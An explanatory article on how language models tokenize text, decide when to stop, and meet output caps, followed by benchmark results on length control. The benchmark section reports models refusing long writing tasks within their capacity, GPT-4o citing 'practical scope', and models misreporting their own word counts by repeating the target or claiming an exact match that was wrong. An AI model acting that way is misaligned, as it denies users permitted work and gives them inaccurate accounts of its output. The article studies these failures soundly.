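# Whether language models can track how many tokens they have written, and why they overrun output limits

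## How does a language model write, and what ends its reply?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating this step, adding one token at a time. Nobody fixes the exact length of a reply in advance. A reply ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end, or when it reaches a maximum number of tokens and the software running the model cuts it off.

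Users and developers often want more exact control over length, such as a 500-word summary or an answer that finishes its last sentence before the cut-off. Models miss such targets often enough to raise the question of whether they keep anything like a count of the tokens they have written, and whether any such count affects when they stop. Part of the answer follows from how models generate text, without any experiments.

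### Tokens, words and characters

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from a compression method called byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains the method with a toy alphabet of a, b and c and the string abcababc. The most common neighbouring pair is ab, so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, which the method replaces with e, giving ede. These two steps shorten the string from eight symbols to three and expand the vocabulary from three symbols to five. On a large body of internet text, the same procedure gives each of the most common words its own token and leaves rarer words in fragments.

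A short sentence shows the result. Sanders (2022), in *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to OpenAI's tokenizer, splits "tiktoken is great!" like this:

t | ik | token | is | great | !

That makes six tokens, three words and 18 characters. Each of the two spaces is part of the token that follows it, so the fourth token is a space plus "is".

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so 500 words come to roughly 670 tokens. But the ratio varies considerably with the text and the tokenizer. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and takes 27 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). When Sanders tested several OpenAI encodings, a nine-character Japanese birthday greeting took 14 tokens in the older ones and nine in the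 newest, while "2 + 2 = 4" rose from five tokens to seven. When Anthropic changed tokenizers for Claude Opus 4.7, the same input took 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

A word's token also depends on its capitalization and position. In an example from OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, "red" gets one token number in the middle of a sentence, another with a capital letter, and a third with a capital at the start of the text. Numbers split unevenly too. In the worked example in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), 127 is one token and 677 is two.

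Even a perfect count of tokens would not be a count of words or characters. *Training-Free Character-Length Control in Summarization with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that fixing the number of output tokens does not in general fix the number of characters in the decoded text. This matters because output caps are set in tokens, while people usually ask for a length in words. Many recent models also write reasoning tokens, in which they work towards an answer, before the answer itself. OpenAI counts these as output even though they do not appear in the answer text, so a two-line reply can use up far more of the cap than its two lines would alone.

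### The generation loop

Each step of writing begins with the whole text so far: the prompt plus whatever the model has already written. The network turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that repeatedly update them. The vector a model holds for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. From the final hidden state at the last token, the network computes one score for every entry in its vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands of tokens or more. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

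probability of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software picks "all", the network computes new probabilities for the longer text, and "the" is the most likely next token, at 0.77.

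A setting controls how the software picks each token. It can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. When sampling, a parameter called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens, and Baptista and colleagues note that sampling turns into greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero.

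The loop never revises a token, so a model that has written a 300-token introduction cannot go back and shorten it. The software can easily count how many times the loop has run, but the loop as described does not pass that number to the network. The network receives the tokens and whatever its position encoding conveys about their order.

### The end token and the output cap

One entry in the vocabulary is the end token, often written EOS for "end of sequence". When the software picks it, the reply ends. Baptista and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen-2.5 with three billion parameters, a puzzle and told it to answer only yes or no. The model wrote "Yes" followed immediately by its end token.

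The network scores the end token like any other token and has no separate mechanism for stopping. The softmax converts all the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the end token's probability depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. Suppose exp(score) is 1 for the end token and adds up to 199 for all the other tokens. The chance of stopping is then 1 in 200. If the text reaches a point where few continuations fit, and the total for the other tokens falls to 1, the chance of stopping rises to one half, even though the end token's score is the same. After "So long and thanks for", the end token has almost no probability because the four most likely words take practically all of it, but after the full stop at the end of a summary, the competition from other tokens is much weaker.

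The picking rule can also shut the end token out. Many systems sample only from a shortlist of the most probable tokens at each step. If the end token never makes the shortlist, the text never ends. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* proved a version of this in 2020 for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer on which today's large models mostly rest.<br>

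The 2020 proof applies even to a model that gives every endless text a probability of zero, so the fault lies in the mismatch between the model and the rule for picking tokens. The paper's remedy is a network whose end token must eventually become the most probable.

A reply can also end because it reaches an output cap. Anthropic's programming interface returns a code with each of Claude's replies that records why it stopped, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the possible values. The code "end_turn" means that the model finished naturally, and "max_tokens" means that the reply reached the cap. Other codes cover events such as a refusal or a call to an outside tool. One sample request asks for an explanation of quantum physics with a cap of ten tokens, so the reply will almost certainly be truncated, meaning that the cap cuts it off before it is complete.

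*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) describes a cap in the same mathematical terms as the end token. A model with a maximum length T ends with probability exactly 1 once it has written T tokens. This probability is for the model and the software together. The network's own probability of ending at that step may be close to zero if the text is in the middle of a sentence.

### The stop probability

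Write h(t) for the stop probability at step t: the chance that the next token is the end token, given that the reply has not ended yet. Statisticians call such a quantity a hazard rate. Let T be the step at which the end token appears. For a reply to end at step t, it must fail to end at steps 1, 2 and so on up to t − 1, and then end at t. Multiplying the chances gives

P(T = t) = h(t) × (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1))

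*Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias* (2020) uses the same expression for the length of a transcript. Within a single reply, the stop probability depends on the words so far and fluctuates from token to token. Across many replies to the same prompt, h(t) is the share of replies reaching step t that end there, and the formula gives the distribution of reply lengths.

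Suppose a model has no information about length, and its stop probability is 1/200 at every step. Its replies will average 200 tokens, but their lengths will vary much more than if the model were targeting 200. Half will end within 139 tokens, and about 13%, or (199/200)^400, will run past 400. A reply that has already reached 400 tokens will continue for another 200 on average, just as a new one would, because the stop probability doesn't depend on how many tokens came before.

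If the target is 500 tokens, give or take ten, a stop probability fixed at 1/500 gives the right average length, but only about 1.5% of replies end between steps 490 and 510. About 62% end earlier and 36% end later. A different constant would not help, because 1/500 is already about the best one for this target.

Ending most replies inside the window requires a very different pattern of stop probabilities. To lose no more than 5% of replies before step 490, the stop probability has to average about 1 in 9,500 over the first 489 steps. To end 90% of the remaining replies inside the window, it then has to average about 1 in 10. The probability therefore has to rise roughly a thousandfold around step 490, and even then only about 85% of replies end in the window. The task is harder still because a well-formed reply can end only where a sentence does. By OpenAI's rough figures, one or two sentences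 take about 30 tokens, so a window of 21 tokens may contain only one suitable place to stop, or none.

The stop probability can rise at step 490 and not at step 200 only if the network's computation differs between the two steps. One possible difference is an internal estimate of how much the model has written or how much is left.

The other is a plan for a text that happens to have the right size. The "Yes" in the traveller puzzle needed no counting, because the answer was complete after one word. A list of ten items can end after the tenth. A model that sets out to write five paragraphs of about 100 tokens each will land somewhere near 500 without counting tokens. If paragraph lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, the total has a standard deviation of about 45, and only about 19% of replies fall within ten tokens of the target. That is far more than 1.5%, but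 a count would allow a much higher share.

Cues in the text can also end a reply too soon. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes returns a reply of two or three tokens with no content, marked as a natural finish. This typically happens after developers add text right after a tool's result. The added text makes the user appear to speak after every tool result, and the model follows that pattern by ending its turn.

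### Where an estimate of length could sit

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for large language models, takes in vectors called hidden states from the layer below and produces updated ones. The model computes the end token's score from these hidden states, so any estimate of length it has must be in them or computable from them. Researchers can record the hidden states while the model writes.

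Information passes between tokens through attention. At each layer, an attention head compares the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens, weights each earlier token by how well it matches, and adds the weighted average of their contents to the current vector. A layer has many heads, which can pick up different relationships. Jurafsky and Martin describe work in which some heads link a verb's direct object back to the verb, and others link a pronoun to an earlier mention of the same person. To help with length, a head would have to gather information that changes as the text grows.

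Researchers train a small predictor, called a probe, to read a quantity from a model's hidden states without changing the model. In the university lecture *Probing / interpretability*, Iyyer (2024) describes the usual kind, a classifier that predicts a linguistic property from a model's representations. A probe for length predicts a number, such as how many tokens the model has written or how many are still to come. If the probe predicts this number well, the hidden states contain that information, but the stop probability may not depend on it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe what the model does.

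Some early evidence suggests that learning when to stop leads a network to track length in its hidden states. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compares networks trained to predict the end token with otherwise identical networks that were not, on three tasks. The hidden states of the first group tracked the length of the generated sequence, and those of the second did not show the same pattern. This tracking did not carry over to sequences longer than those in training. When the researchers made every network write to the correct length, the first group did worse on long sequences than the second.

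## Who enforces an output limit, the model or the software around it?

The serving software, the program that runs the generation loop, enforces the output limit by comparing its own count of the tokens with the cap. The model normally receives neither number. It does receive a length instruction such as "write 500 words", but the software doesn't enforce that instruction.

### The counter in the generation loop

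Apart from the end token and the cap, a stop string can end a reply. This is a piece of text that a developer lists in the request for that purpose. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

```
text = prompt
written = 0
repeat:
    scores = model(text)
    token = pick(scores)
    text = text + token
    written = written + 1
    if token is the end token:          finish, status "stop"
    if the reply has a stop string:     finish, status "stop"
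    if written >= cap:                  finish, status "length"
```

The call model(text) passes only the text to the network, so the variables "written" and "cap" stay in the software. The order of the checks follows vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Its current code checks the newest token first and compares the count with the cap last. An older version, vLLM's *stop checker*, looks for stop strings between those two checks.

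Suppose a developer asks for an explanation of quantum physics with a cap of ten tokens, as in Anthropic's sample request, and each word of the reply is one token:

Quantum | physics | describes | how | matter | and | energy | behave | at | very

After each of the first nine tokens, the software finds no end token, no stop string and a count below ten, so it runs the network again. The tenth token, "very", brings the count to the limit, so the software returns the unfinished sentence with the status "length" instead of running the network again.

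The end token counts toward the cap, and the software checks for it before checking the cap, so one extra word can change the status. With a cap of ten tokens, "It describes matter and energy at small scales." returns "stop", because the eight words and full stop take nine tokens and the end token comes tenth. Adding "very" before "small" makes the full stop the tenth token, so the software returns "length" even though the sentence is complete. The status "length" means that the count reached the cap, which usually leaves the text unfinished.

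The software also controls whether an end token stops the reply. In vLLM, the ignore_eos setting continues generation after the model produces an end token, and min_tokens prevents a reply from ending before a minimum length. vLLM's sampling settings cap output at 16 tokens by default, or about 12 English words.

If the software fails to apply a cap, the model does not enforce it instead. Dediu, in *`max_output_tokens` isn't respected when using `gemini-2.5-flash` model*, reported such a failure on Google's developer forum. Another user described requesting a "sizeable fun fact about the Roman empire" with a cap of 20 tokens. The response had the status for a normal finish and no sign that the cap had applied.

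### What the model receives

In vLLM, a request's final output cap depends partly on the number of tokens in the prompt, so the software calculates the cap after those tokens are fixed.

Commercial services do not publish their serving code, but Anthropic's documentation supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Context windows*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 of November 2026, names only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as models that automatically receive a running count of their remaining space. That count is for the context window, the most tokens a model can handle at once, and not for the output cap. Developers can give another model an explicit budget only if it supports a separate feature for doing so.

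A model that does not receive the cap cannot plan for it. Suppose a developer sends the same prompt twice, once with a cap of 10 tokens and once with a cap of 10,000. The model receives the same input both times, so it assigns the same probabilities to the first token, and to each later token as long as the preceding text is the same. The cap therefore does not make the model more likely to stop as it approaches the tenth token. The first reply may be only the first ten tokens of an answer that the model would have continued for pages.

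Developers can still choose a cap that rarely truncates replies, but it may have to be far above the average reply length. The simple model from the previous section has a stop probability of 1/200 at every step, so its replies average 200 tokens. A cap of 200 tokens would truncate 37% of them. To truncate no more than 1%, the cap would have to be about 920 tokens. Real replies to a single prompt may vary less in length, in which case the cap can be closer to the average.

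People sometimes use a cap when they want a shorter answer. On Google Cloud's community forum, TheRealMikeD described setting maxOutputTokens to keep a Gemini model's replies brief. When the model answered "What is the origin of the universe?", the software cut its text off mid-sentence. TheRealMikeD then asked whether instructions to the model would work better. An instruction can at least affect what the model writes and when it stops, because a request for 150 words, for example, is in the model's input at every step.

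But if the model writes 400 words instead, the software returns all of them and records a normal finish. OpenAI lists token caps and clear instructions as separate ways to control length, and a developer can use both. For example, a developer might ask for 150 words, or roughly 200 tokens, and set a cap of 400 tokens, so that the cap cuts off the response only if the model goes far over.

With a stop string, the software can end a reply at a point the model chooses. In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt tells Claude to generate text until it says END, and the request lists END as a stop string. The software ends the reply when Claude writes END, but the stop string doesn't limit how much Claude writes before that.

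### Parameter names and statuses

Each provider has its own name for the cap and its own code for a reply that reached it. OpenAI names the cap max_output_tokens in its newer Responses interface and max_completion_tokens in its Chat Completions interface. OpenAI's *Class ChatCompletion.Choice.FinishReason* gives "length" as the code for a truncated Chat Completions reply, and Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* gives "MAX_TOKENS" for Google's models. The codes are similar enough that NVIDIA's *Enum FinishReason*, part of a software library that handles several providers' replies, converts the Anthropic and OpenAI versions into a single value, "Length".

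As of December 2026, the names are:

| Interface | Output cap | Status at the cap | Status after a normal finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Messages | max_tokens | max_tokens | end_turn |
| OpenAI, Responses | max_output_tokens | incomplete, with the reason max_output_tokens | completed |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | max_completion_tokens | length | stop |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | maxOutputTokens | MAX_TOKENS | STOP |
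| vLLM | max_tokens | length | stop |

Some of these codes are more specific than others. Google's STOP and Chat Completions' "stop" cover both a natural end and a stop string, so they don't show whether the model produced its end token. Anthropic has a separate code for stop strings and also returns the string that ended the reply. vLLM also has a "repetition" code for replies that the software ends because the model is repeating a pattern. Without that check, such a reply might run to the cap.

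Anthropic's API returns a truncated reply as a successful response, with the cause in the stop_reason field. A program that checks only for errors will treat the reply as complete.

### How reasoning tokens use up the cap

In OpenAI's current guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, max_output_tokens limits the combined total of reasoning tokens, visible text and hidden formatting tokens. Anthropic also counts Claude's reasoning tokens, which it calls thinking tokens, toward max_tokens. vLLM compares the cap with the total number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens.

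OpenAI illustrates the problem with a request for a short computer script that transposes a matrix, with a cap of 300 tokens. Suppose the script takes 150 tokens. The result then depends on how much the model reasons first:

| Reasoning tokens | Room left for the answer | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | The whole script |
| 280 | 20 | The first 20 tokens of the script |
| 300 | 0 | Nothing |

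The answer comes last, so running out of tokens cuts it short or leaves it empty. The user pays for 300 output tokens in both truncated cases, because the provider bills reasoning as output. OpenAI's sample code includes the message "Ran out of tokens during reasoning" for when the answer is empty.

A cap of 300 is very low for such a model. OpenAI says these models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start using them. A 25,000-token cap would leave room for the 150-token script even after 24,800 tokens of reasoning. The amount of reasoning also varies between requests, so a cap that was enough for one can be too low for the next. Anthropic notes this variation for Claude's adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much to reason.

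In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to emphasize the importance of "API compliance", with a cap of 100 tokens. The answer was empty and the status was MAX_TOKENS. The usage record lists 10 prompt tokens and 109 tokens in total, so the model probably used the other 99 for reasoning.

A second user, in *Incomplete text output*, set a cap of 200 tokens for one-sentence summaries of phone calls and got "The root cause is inconsis" from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is only a small part of 200 tokens. The user suspected that reasoning had used the rest, which fits a reply in the thread that described the cap as a combined budget. The text stops mid-word because the cap is in tokens, not words.

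The same thing happens with OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 forum post, *Responses API*, a developer described replies that contained reasoning items but no message. The output token count was above zero, but an application using these replies would show the user no text.

### When the context window runs out first

The context window sets a second limit, because it has to hold both the input and the output. According to Anthropic, Claude's newest models have windows of one million tokens, but a single request can produce at most 128,000 tokens of output. The output cap takes effect long before the window is full when the prompt is short, but a very long prompt or conversation can fill the window first.

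If a model has a window of 200,000 tokens, an input of 190,000 fits, but adding an output cap of 20,000 brings the total to 210,000. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described a validation error in this case for models from Claude Sonnet 3.7 onwards, so the model would not have written anything. The error had replaced an earlier practice of silently cutting the context down. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, from the same month, already described a different outcome for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

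That newer outcome applies to Claude 4.5 and later models. As of late 2026, Anthropic accepts the request and lets the model write until the window is full, which happens after 10,000 tokens in this example. The reply then ends with the status "model_context_window_exceeded". Older models still return the error unless the developer opts in to the new behaviour. If the input alone is too long for the window, every model returns an error.

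vLLM also rejects a prompt that exceeds the window by itself, and it rejects a cap that is larger than the whole window. Otherwise it lowers the cap to the room that is left. The effective cap in vLLM is the smallest of several numbers, including the developer's cap, the window minus the input, and any default set on the server. In the example it would be 10,000, and a reply of that length would end with the ordinary status "length".

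OpenAI likewise returns the same status, "incomplete" with the reason max_output_tokens, whether the generated tokens reach the cap or the end of the context window. A developer who responds by raising the cap will gain nothing if the window was the limit.

Sometimes a third program adjusts the cap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sends requests to the model on a user's behalf. If the service rejects a request because the input and max_tokens together exceed the limit, Claude Code retries with a smaller max_tokens. If no reduction would be enough, it compacts the conversation instead.

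Reasoning can also fill the window over several turns. The October 2025 rule automatically removed earlier turns' reasoning from the conversation, but Anthropic now keeps it by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and several others. If each of three turns contains 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the fourth starts with 30,000 fewer tokens available than under the old rule. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6, whose models receive the available reasoning from earlier turns by default.

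### Why the software cannot force a finished answer

The software could easily put an end token at the cap by raising that token's score so far above the others that the picking rule had to choose it. In the quantum physics example, the tenth token would then be the end token instead of "very", and the user would receive "Quantum physics describes how matter and energy behave at". The sentence would still be incomplete, and it would be one word shorter. The status would be "stop", so a program that checks for truncation would miss it.

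An end token marks where the text stops but does not change the words before it. The sentence "It describes matter and energy at small scales." fits within ten tokens because the model chose a shorter sentence from the first token, and the loop cannot change that choice when the count reaches the cap.

The software could start earlier and favour the end token at the first full stop after, say, 80% of the cap. More outputs would then end on a complete sentence, but the answers could still be incomplete. A ten-step proof that stops after step seven has not proved its result. Only the model can make the content fit, by choosing what to include, and it needs information about the limit while it still has room to adjust.

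When Claude calls an outside tool, it writes the call in a fixed format that another program has to read. If the cap cuts the call off halfway, adding an end token will not supply the missing part, and Anthropic tells developers to resend the request with a higher cap. However, software can force a model to stop reasoning and still let it write an answer. For example, vLLM can count reasoning tokens separately and force the marker that ends the reasoning.

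When ordinary text is cut off, the software can send the truncated reply back to the model, ask it to continue from where it left off, and join the pieces, as Anthropic's sample code does. That code caps each reply at 4,096 tokens and makes at most three attempts, so the joined answer can run to 12,288 tokens, three times the cap. Where a developer cannot allow the extra length, Anthropic suggests adding a notice telling the reader that the text is incomplete.

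## How closely do models keep to a requested length, and can they say how much they have written?

The length of a reply to an instruction such as "write 500 words" depends on the model, because serving software does not enforce the instruction. Tests of how well models follow such instructions cover three abilities: measuring the length of a supplied text, reporting the length of a reply the model has just written, and stopping at a target length.

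Keeping to a requested length, counting the words in a given text, and tracking how much one has written are separate abilities. A model can stop near 500 words by planning its paragraphs, without counting anything. It can count the words in a letter it is given by numbering them, but may have no such count while writing its own letter. When asked for 500 words, it can report that it wrote 500 by copying the number from the request.

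### Stopping at a target length

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models follow length instructions, using 10,800 tasks. The researchers started with 360 requests, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries. They paired each request with ten lengths, doubling from 16 words to 8,192. For each length, they set three tasks, which asked for a reply of that length, at most that length, or at least that length. For Chinese, they counted characters instead of words.

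Earlier tests mostly covered shorter replies. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues added length limits to two existing sets of questions for chat models, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and found that models often broke the limits. Much newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

LIFEBench first calculates a length deviation for each reply:

length deviation = (words written − words requested) ÷ words requested

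It then converts the deviation into a length score from 0 to 100. For "equal to" instructions, the score is

100 × exp(5 × deviation) if the reply is too short

100 × exp(−2 × deviation) if the reply is exact or too long

Suppose a user requests 256 words and the model writes 192. The deviation is −64 ÷ 256, or −0.25, and the score is 100 × exp(−1.25), which is about 29. A reply of 320 words is too long by the same amount and scores 100 × exp(−0.5), or about 61. Zhang and colleagues penalized short replies more heavily because a user can delete extra words more easily than supply missing ones. A score of 60 corresponds to a reply about 10% too short or 26% too long.

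These are some of the scores:

| Model | Equal to 16 words | Equal to 1,024 | Equal to 8,192 | Equal to, average | At most, average | At least, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 77.8 | 16.7 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 58.0 | 58.1 | 36.1 | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 37.0 | 39.4 | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 69.0 | 1.6 | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
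| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 32.8 | 3.7 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Of the 26 models, only the first three in the table averaged 60 or more on "equal to" instructions. All three reason before answering, but reasoning models did not always score higher. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 47.7, below the 54.3 of DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly.

Models tended to overrun short targets and fall short of long ones. When asked for 16 words, five of the 26 models averaged more than 32. When asked for 8,192 words, 15 models averaged less than half that.

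GPT-4o's English replies averaged within 12% of the requested length for every target from 16 to 1,024 words. Raising the target further hardly changed the average. The reported deviations imply averages of about 950 words for a target of 1,024, 1,100 for 2,048, 1,020 for 4,096 and 980 for 8,192.

Replies can average close to the requested length even when individual replies run far over or under it. When asked for 1,024 words, GPT-4o missed by 12% on average across the two languages, or roughly 120 words.

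The "at most" scores are much higher, and 19 of the 26 models averaged above 90. But any reply within the limit scores 100, however short. In an extension of the test with a 16,384-word limit, GPT-4o mini's replies averaged about 820 words, 95% below the limit, and scored 100.

An "at most" score is informative only if the model would otherwise have exceeded the limit. In LIFEBench, that happened mainly with low limits. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.8 with a limit of 16 words but 99.2 with a limit of 2,048. The second score doesn't show that the model could keep to a limit, because it rarely wrote 2,048 words anyway.

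"At least" instructions have the opposite weakness, since any reply that is long enough scores 100. For minimums of up to 512 words, 23 of the 26 models scored above 90. At a minimum of 8,192 words, 18 of them scored below 40, and GPT-4o scored 1.9.

### Requests for very long replies

Providers publish a maximum output length for each model, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could reach it. They asked for at least 32,768 words, or fewer if the model's maximum was below 32,768 tokens, and left out summary tasks because their source texts were too short. Only seven models consistently reached the requested length even in their longest 10% of replies, and only Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B did so in their longest 25%.

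For most of the other models, the output cap did not prevent replies of the requested length. o3-mini had a maximum of 100,000 tokens, but when asked for at least 32,768 words, it averaged about 1,000, which is 97% below that minimum. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a gap between what providers claim and what models do. But a published cap does not imply that a model will write that much.

Some models' low scores on the longest English target, 8,192 words, are partly an effect of the test's design, because their output caps were too low to reach it. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen3 models had maximums of about 8,192 tokens, which is roughly 6,100 English words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. A reply that used the whole cap would be 25% too short and would score only 29. GPT-4o's cap was 16,384 tokens, so the cap does not explain its score.

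Some models also refused the task. Zhang and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "exceeds the capacity". They classed a reply with such a phrase as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words, and otherwise as a refusal with an attempt, such as an outline or the opening of a story. Both kinds were very rare when the requested length was 1,024 words or less. At 8,192 words, they together made up more than 10% of replies on average, and nearly half of the replies from o1-mini and o3-mini.

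GPT-4o declined to continue a script for 8,192 words on the grounds that this went beyond the practical scope of the platform. A continuation of that length would have taken about 11,000 tokens, well within the model's output limit.

Refusals make some scores a poor guide to ability. o3-mini scored 16.7 when it had to write exactly 8,192 words, but 76.2 when it had to write at least 8,192. Its replies in the second case fell short by only 12% on average, so it could evidently write at that length. Its exact-length score was 66.9 at 4,096 words, and much of the drop from there probably came from refusals rather than from losing track of the length.

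### Reporting one's own length

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues told models to end each reply with its actual word count, not the target. They used 60 of the requests, with targets from 128 to 8,192 words, and compared each reported count with the true one.

The word counts that models reported were generally closer to the target than the actual lengths of their replies. Models tended to report too few words when they overran a short target and too many when they fell short of a long one. The clearest case was GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, which reported the requested number regardless of how much it had written.

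Models' reports of their own word counts are hard to interpret when the prompt gives a target, because a model may just repeat it. If a model writes 510 words for a target of 512 and reports 512, it may have estimated well or copied the target. Only replies that clearly miss the target can separate the two explanations. o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more accurate reports than most, although Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently reported too few words. These models were also comparatively good at stopping near the target. Better estimates may improve control over length, but more capable models may also just be better at both tasks. Testing models without a target would prevent them from copying it.

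A second experiment required models to insert a marker after every 100 words as they wrote replies with targets from 512 to 8,192 words. With the shorter targets, most models placed their markers close to 100 words apart. With longer ones, some became erratic, and Qwen2.5-7B left gaps of 50 to 800 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning kept accurate intervals at every length. This shows that some models could measure out text as they wrote it, though the task is easier than tracking a total because the model only has to estimate the distance from the last marker.

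Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning is visible, so Zhang and colleagues could also examine how it worked towards a target. When it had to turn a short story into exactly 16 words, it drafted sentences, numbered their words and revised them until the count was right. It used 466 words of reasoning to produce a final sentence with the required 16 words.

When asked for 1,024 words, the model added up its word counts for whole sentences, some of which were wrong. It counted ten words in "It looked like the perfect day for the beach", which has nine, and six in "Sarah and I exchanged glances", which has five. After 5,910 words of reasoning, it concluded that its draft had "1024 words exactly", but the reply had 1,088.

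When asked for 8,192 words, the model planned nine sections with a length for each, estimated its finished draft at about 8,200 words, and produced 8,961. Both of the longer replies were within 10% of the target, which is good by the benchmark's standards. But the model reported an exact match for the 1,024-word story when it was off by 64 words, so a report can be wrong even after explicit counting.

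### Counting a finished text

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They collected 1,000 model-written summaries of US government reports, each with a random target between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. For all three models, the average error grew with the length of the summary. The same happened when the researchers asked for the number of words or sentences.

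This experiment tests counting a given text, even though the models had written the summaries. The model estimated the length of a finished summary in its prompt, with no other task to do. While writing, it would need an estimate at every point where the reply could end.

A model may therefore be good at counting words but bad at keeping to a requested length, or the reverse. It could count the words in a finished text by listing them, but it cannot do that in the middle of a summary without spoiling the summary. It could also have a rough internal estimate that helps it stop in time, and still be bad at converting that estimate into a number when asked.

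Xiao and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models that estimated length more accurately also tended to keep closer to their targets. Llama 3.1 8B was much better at estimating words than tokens, and also better at writing to a target in words. Its summaries missed token targets by 109 tokens on average and word targets by 33 words, or roughly 44 tokens. This comparison is more convincing than one between models because it holds general ability fixed. But it is still a correlation, and experience with word limits in training could have improved both skills separately.

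None of the three models came close to controlling length precisely. When asked for summaries of 100 to 400 tokens, Qwen3-4B came within ten tokens of the target 12% of the time, Qwen3-8B 15% and Llama 6%. In the first section's example, a plan of five paragraphs with no counting put 19% of replies within ten tokens of 500. The models did better when asked for an exact number of sentences, from five to 30. Llama wrote the right number 47% of the time and Qwen3-8B 36%. Xiao and colleagues then tested whether a running count from outside the model would help.

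The unit matters in other tests as well. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of LIFEBench with targets in tokens. GPT-4o scored 35.5 on "equal to" instructions, 77.9 on "at most" and 98.5 on "at least", which implies that it usually wrote too much. It may have treated tokens as words. A 500-word reply to a request for 500 tokens would be about a third too long, but GPT-4o's average deviation on "equal to" instructions was 74%, so this would not explain the whole error.

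Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, tested both counting and exact-length writing in English, Chinese and Korean. Their benchmark uses "token" to mean a whole word in English and a single character in Chinese and Korean, not the units that a model processes. In the counting task, the model received a string of five to 254 words and had to say how many there were. The English strings were consecutive entries from a list of common words, so the model had no sentence structure to help it count. In the writing task, the model had to write text of a set length, such as an English sentence about climate with exactly 37 words.

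Only an exact answer counted as correct. This is a far stricter standard than LIFEBench's, where a reply of 76 words to a request for 75 would score 97. Zhao and colleagues' combined results for the two tasks include:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 98.2% |
| o3 | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.9% |

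Accuracy fell steeply with length, both when models counted words and when they wrote to a requested word count. For fewer than ten words, the average model got more than 60% right on each task. Above 75 words, it got less than 20% right when counting and less than 10% when writing. The lower figure for writing fits the idea that stopping at a target takes more than the ability to count, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the writing task requiring a sentence on a given topic.

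The exception was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored between 80% and 100% on both tasks at every length up to about 250 words. So by 2025, one model could write to an exact length in that range most of the time. The collapse in the average showed a weakness of most models at the time, not a limit on all language models.

### Results from 2026

Newer models clearly do better than the 2025 results on very long replies. Models without room to reason still have difficulty producing exact lengths, and some frontier models far exceed length limits.

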